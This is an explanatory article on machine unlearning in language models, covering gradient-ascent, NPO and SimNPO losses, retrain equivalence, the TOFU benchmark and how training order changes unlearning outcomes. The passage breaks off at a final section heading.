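# Judging machine unlearning when the training history is unknown

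## What machine unlearning is and how it has been judged

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some training data from a trained model, or a piece of knowledge or a behaviour the model learned from that data, without retraining the model from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have since extended the term to cover removing knowledge of hazardous biology, copyrighted novels, toxic language and planted backdoors from models.

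Evaluators usually judge unlearning by whether the unlearned model behaves like a model that never saw the data. To determine this, they need some knowledge of how the developers trained the original model, but for many models they know little or nothing about the training.

### How training shapes a model

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. It is written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

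Training sets a model's weights through a series of gradient steps. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. Over many steps, the traces of one document spread across many weights and mix with the traces of others.

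Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens from the web, gives the model its general command of language and facts. Fine-tuning then takes further gradient steps on a smaller, chosen dataset. A model usually goes through several rounds of fine-tuning: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, safety tuning on examples of refusing harmful requests, and specialist tuning on, say, worked mathematics or a company's own documents. The model's training history consists of the data, the order of the stages, the settings and the intermediate copies of the weights.

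### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning starts by dividing the training data into two sets. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, or examples that represent the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest.

Exact unlearning discards the model and trains a new one on the retain set alone. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) that the only known exact methods for neural networks retrain all or part of the model. Retraining only part of it works if the developer planned for it. In a scheme called SISA, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and later retrains only the sub-models whose shards contained the unwanted examples. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language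 models because they require a special training pipeline and extra storage. They also cannot be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Approximate unlearning alters the trained weights, which takes a fraction of the computation that retraining would. In the 2023 unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, 1,121 teams tried to remove certain people's photographs from a model that guesses age from faces, in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

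For language models, the approximate methods that need the least computation use only gradients computed on the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls this local unlearning. It appeals to anyone who has only a model's weights and a list of unwanted examples. Three local methods recur in the literature.

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set $D_f$. The program lowers

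$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the examples. In words, it pushes down the probability of every forget-set answer. The logarithm of a probability has no floor as the probability nears zero, so the pushing never finishes. Probabilities also have to sum to one, and nothing in the formula steers what the unwanted answers lose towards sensible alternatives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the consequence in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024): an answer that the model has already all but abandoned still produces a gradient of nearly full size, the weights keep moving, and within a short time the model writes gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

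Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, measures each probability against $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before unlearning. Write $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's present probability to its starting one. The program then lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],$$

with $\beta$ a positive setting. The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which equals that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by the weight $2\pi_\theta^{\beta}/(\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta})$. At the outset the two models agree, the weight is 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, once an answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, the weight is about 0.18. So NPO drives the unwanted answers down and eases off example by example as they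 fall. In a simplified setting (logistic regression) Zhang and colleagues proved that a model under gradient ascent drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected that the starting model is a poor guide to how much pushing each example needs. An answer that the starting model already thought unlikely needs little, yet NPO lowers it further relative to where it began, while strongly memorised answers get too little of the effort. Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy and divides the answer's log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$. That turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, $p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, which takes the place of the ratio $r$:

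$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+e^{\gamma}p^{\beta})\big].$$

SimNPO lowers the average log-probability per token. The loss has less effect on an answer as its tokens become improbable, whatever their initial probability, and less effect on long answers than on short ones. The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero. The formula varies between papers. Yu and colleagues print the loss without dividing by length, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which uses SimNPO as a baseline, averages over answer tokens. Because of this variation, papers that report SimNPO results should include the loss they used.

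In practice, researchers often add a second term that rewards the model for keeping its performance on retain-set examples. Fan and colleagues included such a term when they produced their published NPO and SimNPO scores. This means the methods they scored are no longer local, and someone without the retain set cannot count on matching those scores.

### The retrained model as the yardstick

Retrain equivalence is the standard that an unlearned model should behave like one trained from the start without the forget set. Two definitions are in use, and they require different evidence.

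Yu and colleagues define it by the distance between predictions. Take an unlearned model $\theta_u$, a retrained model $\theta_r$ and a test set of $m$ items, and compute

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Retrain equivalence holds if the mean squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on a test set stays below a chosen tolerance. Anyone with both models can check this, but the result depends on which items are in the test set.

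The older definition comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It allows for chance. Training starts from random weights and takes its batches in random order, so a developer who retrains twice gets two slightly different models, and the fair comparison is between the whole range of models that retraining could produce and the whole range that unlearning could produce. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the training procedure, $D$ for all the training data and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning algorithm. Then $\mathcal{U}$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

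$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D_f,D)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two sides exchanged. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 means that no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, give or take $\delta$. Exact unlearning is the case where both numbers are zero.

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data, based on the model's outputs. It can be used to judge unlearning because a forget-set example that still looks like a training example after unlearning has left a trace in the model.

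The organisers of the NeurIPS competition used a similar test to estimate $\varepsilon$. They produced many retrained and many unlearned copies of the model, ran each forget-set photograph through all of them, and looked for the rule that best distinguished the two groups by their outputs. If $\delta$ is negligible and the best rule misclassifies a quarter of each group, the estimate is $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1. If the best rule does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. The method required hundreds of copies, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

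Under either definition, an unlearned model should still get some forget-set questions right, because a retrained model does. If the retain set contains plenty of similar examples, the retrained model learns the pattern from those and generalises. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore count only the additional knowledge that the model gained by training on the forget set as knowledge to remove. The knowledge that remains can be substantial. Fan and colleagues report scores for questions about the content of the forget set on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. The original model scored 62.93 on the news task and 58.32 on the books task, while the retrained model scored 33.32 and 28.90. The unlearning method SimNPO lowered the books score to 0.00, far below the retrained model's score.

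Both definitions also take the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ as given. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes the goal as closeness to "a suitable retraining procedure on the retain set", so the goal depends on which procedure counts as suitable. For a model trained in stages, the procedure includes the order of the stages and the settings of each, and Yu and colleagues found that the order alone changes what local unlearning does. Someone who does not know $\mathcal{A}$ cannot say which retrained model should be the reference model to compare with the unlearned model.

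### TOFU, a test with a known history

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the training history themselves. Maini, Feng and colleagues did so in *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Without preset details, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birthdays in the 1970s and books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the team specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' professions and other attributes in advance. They then fine-tuned an ordinary language model on the 4,000 pairs. The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

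Invented facts allow a controlled test because the model can learn them only from the fine-tuning set. Information about a real novelist is scattered through reviews, encyclopaedias and interviews in the pretraining data, and nobody can list every place from which a model might have learned it. Before fine-tuning on the invented facts, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, presumably because the answers repeat names and phrases from the questions. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.985. The reference model also takes little compute to produce, since only the fine-tuning stage has to be repeated, from the same pretrained weights and without the chosen authors.

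TOFU scores forget quality by comparing the unlearned model with that reference model. For each forget-set question, the scorer divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right one, adjusting for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution, and its p-value is the forget quality score. A second score, model utility, combines performance on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

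When Fan and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the authors, they measured a forget quality of about two in a billion for gradient ascent, 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO. The SimNPO score means that a test using 200 questions about ten authors found no difference between the unlearned model and the reference model in one kind of ratio, which does not show that the two models are the same. Model utility under SimNPO fell only from 0.62 to 0.58, but word overlap on the authors the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.98 to 0.54. All these figures depend on a reference model, which the experimenters could build because they had the pretrained weights, the data and the settings.

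### How training histories go missing

Most people who work with an open model start by downloading its weights, which come with no list of the training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Only 7.1 per cent declared their training datasets in the site's metadata, and 29.6 per cent named the model they were derived from. Some of the others may describe their data in free text, and many are experiments that nobody uses. But prominent releases have gaps too. Of the 41 entries that *What Carries Forward?* (2026) selected for an audit of pretraining disclosure, 27 offered weights with limited access to the code and data behind them. The audit did not cover instruction tuning or any later stage.

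The training history may also be split among several parties. One company pretrains a model, another tunes it to follow instructions, a third trains it further on medical or legal text, and each knows at best its own part. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face are of models that have been modified in this way two or more times in succession.

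Sometimes the developer itself no longer has the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two collections of books, Books1 and Books2. According to a letter from its lawyers, quoted in a timeline of the resulting copyright litigation by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), OpenAI stopped using the collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. The two researchers who created them have left the company, according to a press report reposted by Ben's Bites. Unless another copy survives, OpenAI could not now retrain GPT-3 on its original data minus some forget set, however much it spent. This case may be unusual, because OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset, according to the judge, whom Legal Reader quotes.

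More often the records exist and the developer keeps them private. After California passed a law requiring AI companies to disclose information about their training data, xAI sued in December 2025. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), argued that its datasets and the way it uses them are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a court refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. But the law requires only a high-level summary, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, and nobody could rebuild a training run from that. Large developers also scored lower in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), averaging 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New indicators and newly included companies probably account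 for part of the drop, but training data was among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least.

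## Why models trained on the same data in a different order unlearn differently

Training one starting model on the same datasets in two different orders produces two different models. Yu and colleagues found that if both models then unlearn the same forget set, using the same local method and settings, they drift further apart as the unlearning goes on. If the two share a retrained counterpart, at most one of them can end up close to it.

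Much of the older theory about how training examples influence a model ignores their order. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) explain in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that this is safe only when the loss has a single lowest point and training runs until the model settles there. Language models meet neither condition, because their loss has many low points and pretraining often passes over each document only once. Wang and colleagues estimated the influence of each training batch on a model with 410 million weights. They found that batches from a very short opening stretch and from the later part of training affected the final model most, with a long stretch of low influence in between. The same document can therefore affect the final model strongly or weakly depending on when it appears in training.

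### Two stages of linear regression

Yu and colleagues proved their result for linear regression, where every step can be written down. The model is a list of weights $\theta$, and its prediction for an input $x$ is $x^\top\theta$. A training stage with inputs $X$ and labels $y$ starts from the weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ that the previous stage left. It then finds the weights that minimise $\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$. The second term, a ridge penalty, holds the weights near their previous values, much as a short round of fine-tuning leaves a language model near where it began. The solution is

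$$\theta=(X^\top X+\mu I)^{-1}(X^\top y+\mu\,\theta_{\text{prev}}).$$

Running stage A and then stage B gives $\theta_{AB}$, and the reverse order gives $\theta_{BA}$. Unlearning is gradient ascent on a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and labels $y_U$. Each step with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$\theta+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta-y_U).$$

The proof tracks the difference between the two models, $\Delta_t=\theta_{AB}^{(t)}-\theta_{BA}^{(t)}$, after $t$ steps of ascent. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two training orders give different weights with probability 1, so the starting difference $\Delta_0$ is nonzero.

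Now subtract one model's update from the other's. The forget-set labels appear in both and cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0,\qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U .$$

The matrix $M$ acts only on directions that the forget-set inputs span. The difference $\Delta_0$ is the sum of a part inside that span, $P\Delta_0$, and a part orthogonal to it. $M$ stretches every direction in the span by a positive factor, so $P\Delta_0$ grows exponentially during the ascent. The orthogonal part stays the same however long the ascent runs.

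Theorem 3.1 carries this over from weights to predictions. Take $m$ test items whose inputs register the growing directions; randomly drawn items almost surely do so if there are at least $k$ of them. After some number of steps,

$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t},$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference in predictions used to define retrain equivalence. The number $\sigma$ measures how strongly the test items register the directions in the span. The rate $\rho$ is a positive average of the stretching factors, weighted by how much the two models differ in each direction.

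If both models stayed within a tolerance $\tau$ of the same retrained model, the distance between them could not exceed $4\tau$. The lower bound on that distance eventually exceeds $4\tau$ for any tolerance, and from then on at least one of the two models is outside the tolerance.

An example with two data points can be checked by hand. Stage A is the single input $(1,0)$ with label 1, stage B is the single input $(1,1)$ with label 0, $\mu$ is 1, and training starts from zero weights. Order AB ends at weights $(1/3,-1/6)$, and order BA ends at $(1/2,0)$. If the task is to forget A, the retrained model for both orders is the one trained on B alone, which has weights $(0,0)$.

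With a step size of 0.1, each step of ascent multiplies the error on A by 1.2. The predictions then run as follows.

| Steps of ascent | AB model on A | AB model on B | BA model on A | BA model on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −0.38 | −0.55 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
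| Retrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AB model matches the retrained prediction on A after about 2.2 steps ($\ln 1.5/\ln 1.2$), and the BA model after about 3.8 ($\ln 2/\ln 1.2$). Two steps bring the AB model close to the retrained prediction but move the BA model less than half the required distance. After four steps, the BA model is close to the retrained prediction, but the AB model has overshot it by a wide margin.

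The AB model also has an error that ascent on A cannot fix, no matter when it stops. The input $(1,0)$ has a zero in second place, so ascent on A changes only the first weight and leaves the second at −1/6. When the model's prediction on A becomes correct, its prediction on B is still −1/6 instead of 0.

Knowing the order would help a lot. The ridge solution satisfies $\theta_{\text{prev}}=\theta+\tfrac{1}{\mu}X^\top(X\theta-y)$, so one ascent step of the right size, here 0.5, exactly reverses the most recent training stage. That step takes the BA model from $(1/2,0)$ to $(0,0)$, which is exactly the retrained model, using only the weights and the forget set. If someone wrongly believed that A came last and took the same step from the AB model, they would reach $(-1/3,-1/6)$, which is exactly as far from the retrained model as the AB model was before the step.

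### The forget stage at four positions in a language model's training

A theorem about linear regression may not hold for language models, and two of the usual local methods, NPO and SimNPO, were designed to slow down where gradient ascent diverges. Yu and colleagues therefore tested gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on pretrained Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion weights and pretrained Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion.

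Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning. Three of them always came in the same order, starting with 4,000 examples of following instructions, then the 4,000 TOFU questions about invented authors, then 8,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The other stage, which was later removed, consisted of 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, each opening with the same apology, and it came first, second, third or last. This produced 20 fine-tuned models, and applying each of the three methods to them produced 60 unlearned ones.

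The forgetting score is how far unlearning lowered the average log-likelihood of the apology and of 20 similar phrases. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama under gradient ascent, the scores were 14.9 with the refusal stage first, 7.2 with it second, 8.2 with it third and 2.9 with it last. The data, algorithm and unlearning settings were the same in all four cases. The scores do not fall steadily as the refusal stage moves later, so a simple correction for the age of the forget set would not have predicted them.

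Training order also affected how much unlearning damaged other abilities. Yu and colleagues tested each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, with five attempts per question. Among the largest models, the loss of accuracy after unlearning differed by over 20 per cent between orders, even though their learning rate during unlearning was lower than that of the smaller models.

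Training order seems to affect unlearning through more than the initial likelihood of the refusals, which earlier work had treated as the main influence on how unlearning proceeds. For each of the two smaller Llama models, Yu and colleagues found a pair of orders that gave almost identical predictions before unlearning, on both the refusals and the retained answers. The pair still diverged within a few steps of unlearning, so checking the models' outputs beforehand would have missed the difference.

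Chance accounts for little of the early divergence in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the only one with reported repeat runs. Across four random seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow over the first few steps and widened later. The larger models took up to a day each to fine-tune on four high-end processors, and their results are reported without such intervals. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the size of the effect under full fine-tuning is unknown. Its size is also unknown for scattered facts, which lack the common opening phrase of these refusals.

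Even so, the results weaken many published comparisons of unlearning methods. Yu and colleagues point out that unlearning algorithms differ in how they respond to training order. A benchmark that uses a single model with one training history may therefore rank two methods correctly for that history but wrongly for another.

### The recency effect

In all but one case, models forgot most slowly when the refusal stage came last, just before unlearning. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model under SimNPO, though its forget score with the refusal stage last was still below average. Slower forgetting often came with less damage to the retained abilities, as one would expect if the method had simply done less.

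This trade-off did not always hold. When Yu and colleagues raised the learning rate for the small Qwen model, the version that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget them, and it also had the worst damage elsewhere. In the same check on a Llama model, the recency effect appeared only at the larger learning rates.

They suspect that a model trained last on the forget set fits it unusually closely, because training programs take smaller steps towards the end. But the program restarted this schedule for every stage, so the refusal stage ended with small steps wherever it came in the order. The last position differs in that no later training followed to weaken the refusals.

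The two-point example has the same pattern. The BA model, which learned A last, needs 3.8 steps, while the AB model needs 2.2. Stage B had already lowered the AB model's prediction on A from 1/2 to 1/3. This leaves less to undo and also speeds up the ascent, because the gradient is proportional to the error on A, which stage B increased. It is unknown whether something similar explains the language-model results.

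Examples that a model is slow to forget can still be easy to remove for someone with the right training records. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, simulated a learner that takes examples one at a time and stores its most recent steps. When the deletions were recent, replaying those steps without the deleted examples exactly reproduced the retrained state. For randomly chosen deletions, the same replay left a state error of 205, against 188 for doing nothing, while a replay five times as long reduced it to 0.007. The problems were simple and convex, very different from training a language model. But the ascent step of size 0.5 in the two-point example works for the same reason. The latest stage of training is the easiest to reverse for someone who knows that it was the latest and how it ran.

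### Superficial and deep forgetting

A model that has unlearned one wording of an answer may still produce paraphrases of it. Yu and colleagues call this superficial forgetting, and call it deep forgetting when the paraphrases also become unlikely. To test whether training order determines which kind occurs, they wrote 40 unsafe prompts, each with three answers: a refusal (R) and two differently worded openings of a compliant reply (C and U). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three sets of answers in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn U.

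The outcomes began to differ after five passes over the forget set, and the difference was clear by the tenth. In the two orders in which the model had learned U first, C became less likely along with U, and both became less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only U became unlikely.

The deeper forgetting is better for someone who wants the unsafe behaviour gone, but it is probably worse by the standard of retrain equivalence, because C belongs to the retain set here and a model retrained without U would still have learned to give C. Someone who wants particular examples removed would therefore choose a different winner among these six models than someone who wants a behaviour removed, and neither could predict the result from the algorithm alone. The evidence comes from one small model and 40 prompts, which is enough to show that both outcomes occur but not that learning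 the target first generally leads to deep forgetting.

### Whether each history should have its own target

The argument from divergence depends on the models sharing a retrained counterpart, which they do not always do. Stewart defines the target of unlearning as the original sequence of training events with the deleted ones removed and the rest kept in order. Wang and colleagues likewise define the influence of an example by removing it from the specific step at which a given run used it. Under these definitions, two models with different histories can have different targets, so they could still differ after unlearning succeeds in both.

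In the linear theorem, giving each model its own target makes no difference in the long run. The two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models separate without limit, so at least one model must eventually move far from its own target. The theorem does not establish whether separate targets matter over the few steps that a careful person would take.

In the language-model experiment, all four models have the same target by design, because removing the refusal stage from any of the four sequences leaves instructions, invented authors and mathematics, in that order. In the study of six orders, removing U leaves two groups of models, those with R before C and those with C before R. Each group contains one model that forgot deeply and two that forgot superficially. Models with the same target therefore differ in how deeply they forgot, so different targets cannot explain the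 difference.

A more serious limitation is that Yu and colleagues measured how far the unlearned models were from one another, not how far each was from a retrained model. The difference between two models does set a minimum for the larger of their errors. If their accuracies differ by 20 points, at least one is 10 points or more from any common reference. But the difference doesn't show which one that is, or whether the better of the two is close enough to be useful. Since all four stages took at most about a day for the largest model, it would have been feasible to train a reference model on three stages and measure error as well as inconsistency.

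The experiments also leave out methods that use retained data. In the two-point example, suppose the unlearner ascends on A and then descends on B until the prediction on B is 0. Descent on B moves both weights by the same amount, so the AB model can now reach $(0,0)$, which it could never do by ascent on A alone. But it needs about 3.1 steps of ascent first, and the BA model needs 3.8, so the right stopping point still depends on the order. Someone who holds all of B could instead train on it from zero and skip the unlearning.

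### Order within the forget set, and the wording of the training data

The order in which a method processes the forget set also affects the result. Suppose we try to make the BA model forget both points by taking one ascent step of size 0.1 on each. Starting with A leads to $(0.48,0.08)$, and starting with B leads to $(0.52,0.10)$. The results differ because the first step changes the error that determines the second step.

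Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, found that reordering the same forget set, with the same number of updates, markedly changed the balance between forgetting and retained performance in image and text classifiers. They recommend starting with the examples on which the model is most certain, because uncertain ones cause the weights to drift early. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* reports the same sensitivity on two image datasets, whether examples were sorted by uncertainty, loss or gradient size. Random ordering, the usual practice, gave highly variable results.

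The best ordering is less clear. An earlier study, *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024), found on four datasets that gradient ascent worked better when it processed the hardest examples first. If the model is also uncertain on the hard examples, this contradicts the advice of Kumar and colleagues, though the two studies rank examples by different measures. The person doing the unlearning controls this order and can record it, or can eliminate it by computing each gradient over the whole forget set. Neither step addresses the order of the original training stages.

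Even a complete list of those stages would omit how the training text presented each fact, which also affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models identical facts about invented people and varied only the text that contained them. Facts that appeared in three wordings were harder to remove than facts that appeared in one. When the facts to be kept had the three wordings instead, removal became easier. Removal became much harder when a single passage mixed facts to be removed with facts to be kept, as an ordinary biography would. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with a method that uses retained data, so these effects are not limited to local unlearning.

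### Failures of gradient ascent with a known history

Someone who knew the whole training history could still fail with gradient ascent. In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (NeurIPS 2025), Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues attribute this failure to similarity between the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent relies on being able to lower performance on the forget set without affecting the retain set. When the sets are similar, a model retrained without the forget set performs well on both.

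The clearest case is a forget set picked at random, because its examples are equivalent to fresh test examples for a retrained model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set $F$ differs from its test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$. For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. An unlearning method that drives accuracy on such a set well below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly moving away from the retrained model.

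Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also use a form of logistic regression to analyse methods that combine ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. In the extreme case, every example in both sets is a copy of the same one. Deleting some of the copies leaves the average loss unchanged, so the original and retrained models have the same weight, about 1.75 when the ridge setting is 0.1. But the descent and ascent gradients are equal and opposite, so they cancel, the ridge penalty pulls the weight to zero, and the model loses everything it had learned. For less extreme overlap, they prove that the combined method moves the model away from the retrained one from the first step for a range of forget-set sizes. In those cases, early stopping cannot help, and it would be better to leave the model unchanged.

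Further training on the retain set does not always repair the damage. In an example with 14 points, the original model classifies 13 correctly. Retraining without two of the points keeps the same dividing line and gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. The combined method settles on a different line that gets only 10 right. This line is a local minimum of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning cannot escape it.

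Their experiments, unlike those of Yu and colleagues, measure distance from retrained models directly. For each forget set, they retrained 100 image classifiers and compared their predictions with those of 100 unlearned ones. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either barely changed the original model or broke it. A few runs on a forget set of 10 random images appeared to succeed, but finding them required trying many learning rates and stopping times and choosing the run closest to the retrained models, which is impossible without retrained models to compare against. A second group of runs succeeded in forgetting 0.2 per cent of the data and used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

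This evidence covers image classifiers, and the theory covers very simple models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out more elaborate methods, and they exempt certified methods, which do not aim to worsen performance on the forget set. They also did not test NPO. But their models were trained in the ordinary way on a single dataset, and the training history was known, so a training log would not by itself make ascent reliable.

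### The three-way conflict

Yu and colleagues conclude that a method for unlearning from a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: it works without the training history, it matches the retrained model, and it needs only gradients from the forget set. They call this an impossibility triangle. They prove it for gradient ascent on linear models, and their experiments support it for three methods on language models. Neither the proof nor the experiments cover every possible local method. However, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a related limit for several simple learners that holds whatever the unlearner does with the model and the forget set.

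"At most two" also does not guarantee that every pair is available. In the two-point example, knowing the order makes an exact local removal possible if A came last. If A came first, the second weight stays wrong even with the full history, because only data from stage B could correct it.

One way out of the conflict is to recover the history, some of which may survive in the model itself. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a language model's internal activations carry a signal of how recently the model trained on a given subject. When the experimenters fine-tuned a model in several stages, the average activations for each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training, and simple classifiers could tell the stages apart. But the experimenters found this line using runs whose order they already knew, and they suspect it would not line up the same way across models trained from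 scratch on different data. The line also doesn't record the training settings, which are needed to reverse a stage exactly.

Unlearning methods that give up locality must use retained data. Yu and colleagues warn that the amount needed grows with the variety of what the model learned, which makes such methods hard to scale. Someone who downloaded the weights of a model with undisclosed training data may be unable to use them.

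The remaining option is to give up retrain equivalence. Yu and colleagues note that this fits recent calls to judge unlearning by several practical effects instead of a single retrained baseline. A person with only the weights and a forget set can still measure which answers have changed, which abilities have suffered and how easily the removed content comes back. These measurements don't require knowing the training order, but someone has to decide beforehand which results would count as success.

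## Establish which records, data and access exist

Anyone who receives a removal request should first list which of these they have: a record of the order of the training stages, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the retained data or a sample of it, public data that resemble it, access to the weights or only to the model's answers, and control over future training. Each can provide information about the retrained model that the current weights and the forget set don't.

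### Finding out what survives

If the data and settings for the later training stages survive, anyone with enough computing power can test a developer's statement about the order of those stages by rerunning them. In the two-point example above, the two orders give different weights, so a rerun shows which one was used. A rerun of a large network rarely reproduces the weights exactly, because parallel processors add numbers in a sequence that varies between runs. The tester then has to check whether the stated order produces weights closer to the model's than the alternatives do. Without the data, only indirect signs remain, such as the recency signal in a model's activations, which may support a guess about which stage came last.

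Checkpoints are often easier to find than records. When a company publishes a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions, the base model is a checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows whether one was fine-tuned from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, while separately pretrained models have unrelated weights. The checkpoint is most useful if it predates the forget set. Dates can sometimes prove this, since a model published in March cannot have trained on a document written that June. For documents older than the checkpoint, the only option is membership inference, which gives a probability and can miss a summary of the document elsewhere in the training data.

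If a dataset turns up later, an investigator can show fairly well that the model trained on it, but can hardly show that the model trained on nothing else. A membership test on a single example is weak, but the investigator can pool the scores of thousands of examples and compare them with scores for similar text that the model cannot have seen. The two groups must match in topic and date, which also affect the scores. If the original data no longer exist, similar public data are easy to collect, but nobody can directly measure how closely they resemble the originals.

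Access is the easiest item to establish. Someone with only query access cannot compute gradients or change the model, so the provider has to carry out the removal. The provider can also replace the model without notice, so it is worth saving dated answers to a fixed set of questions before the work starts. Control of future training depends on contracts and on who runs the training, and it matters because some of the strongest methods require preparation before training begins.

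The inventory should also record the evidence for each item, whether that is a rerun, the developer's word or a statistical inference. A guarantee that relies on an item can be no more certain than the evidence for that item.

### Why the weights and the forget set may not be enough

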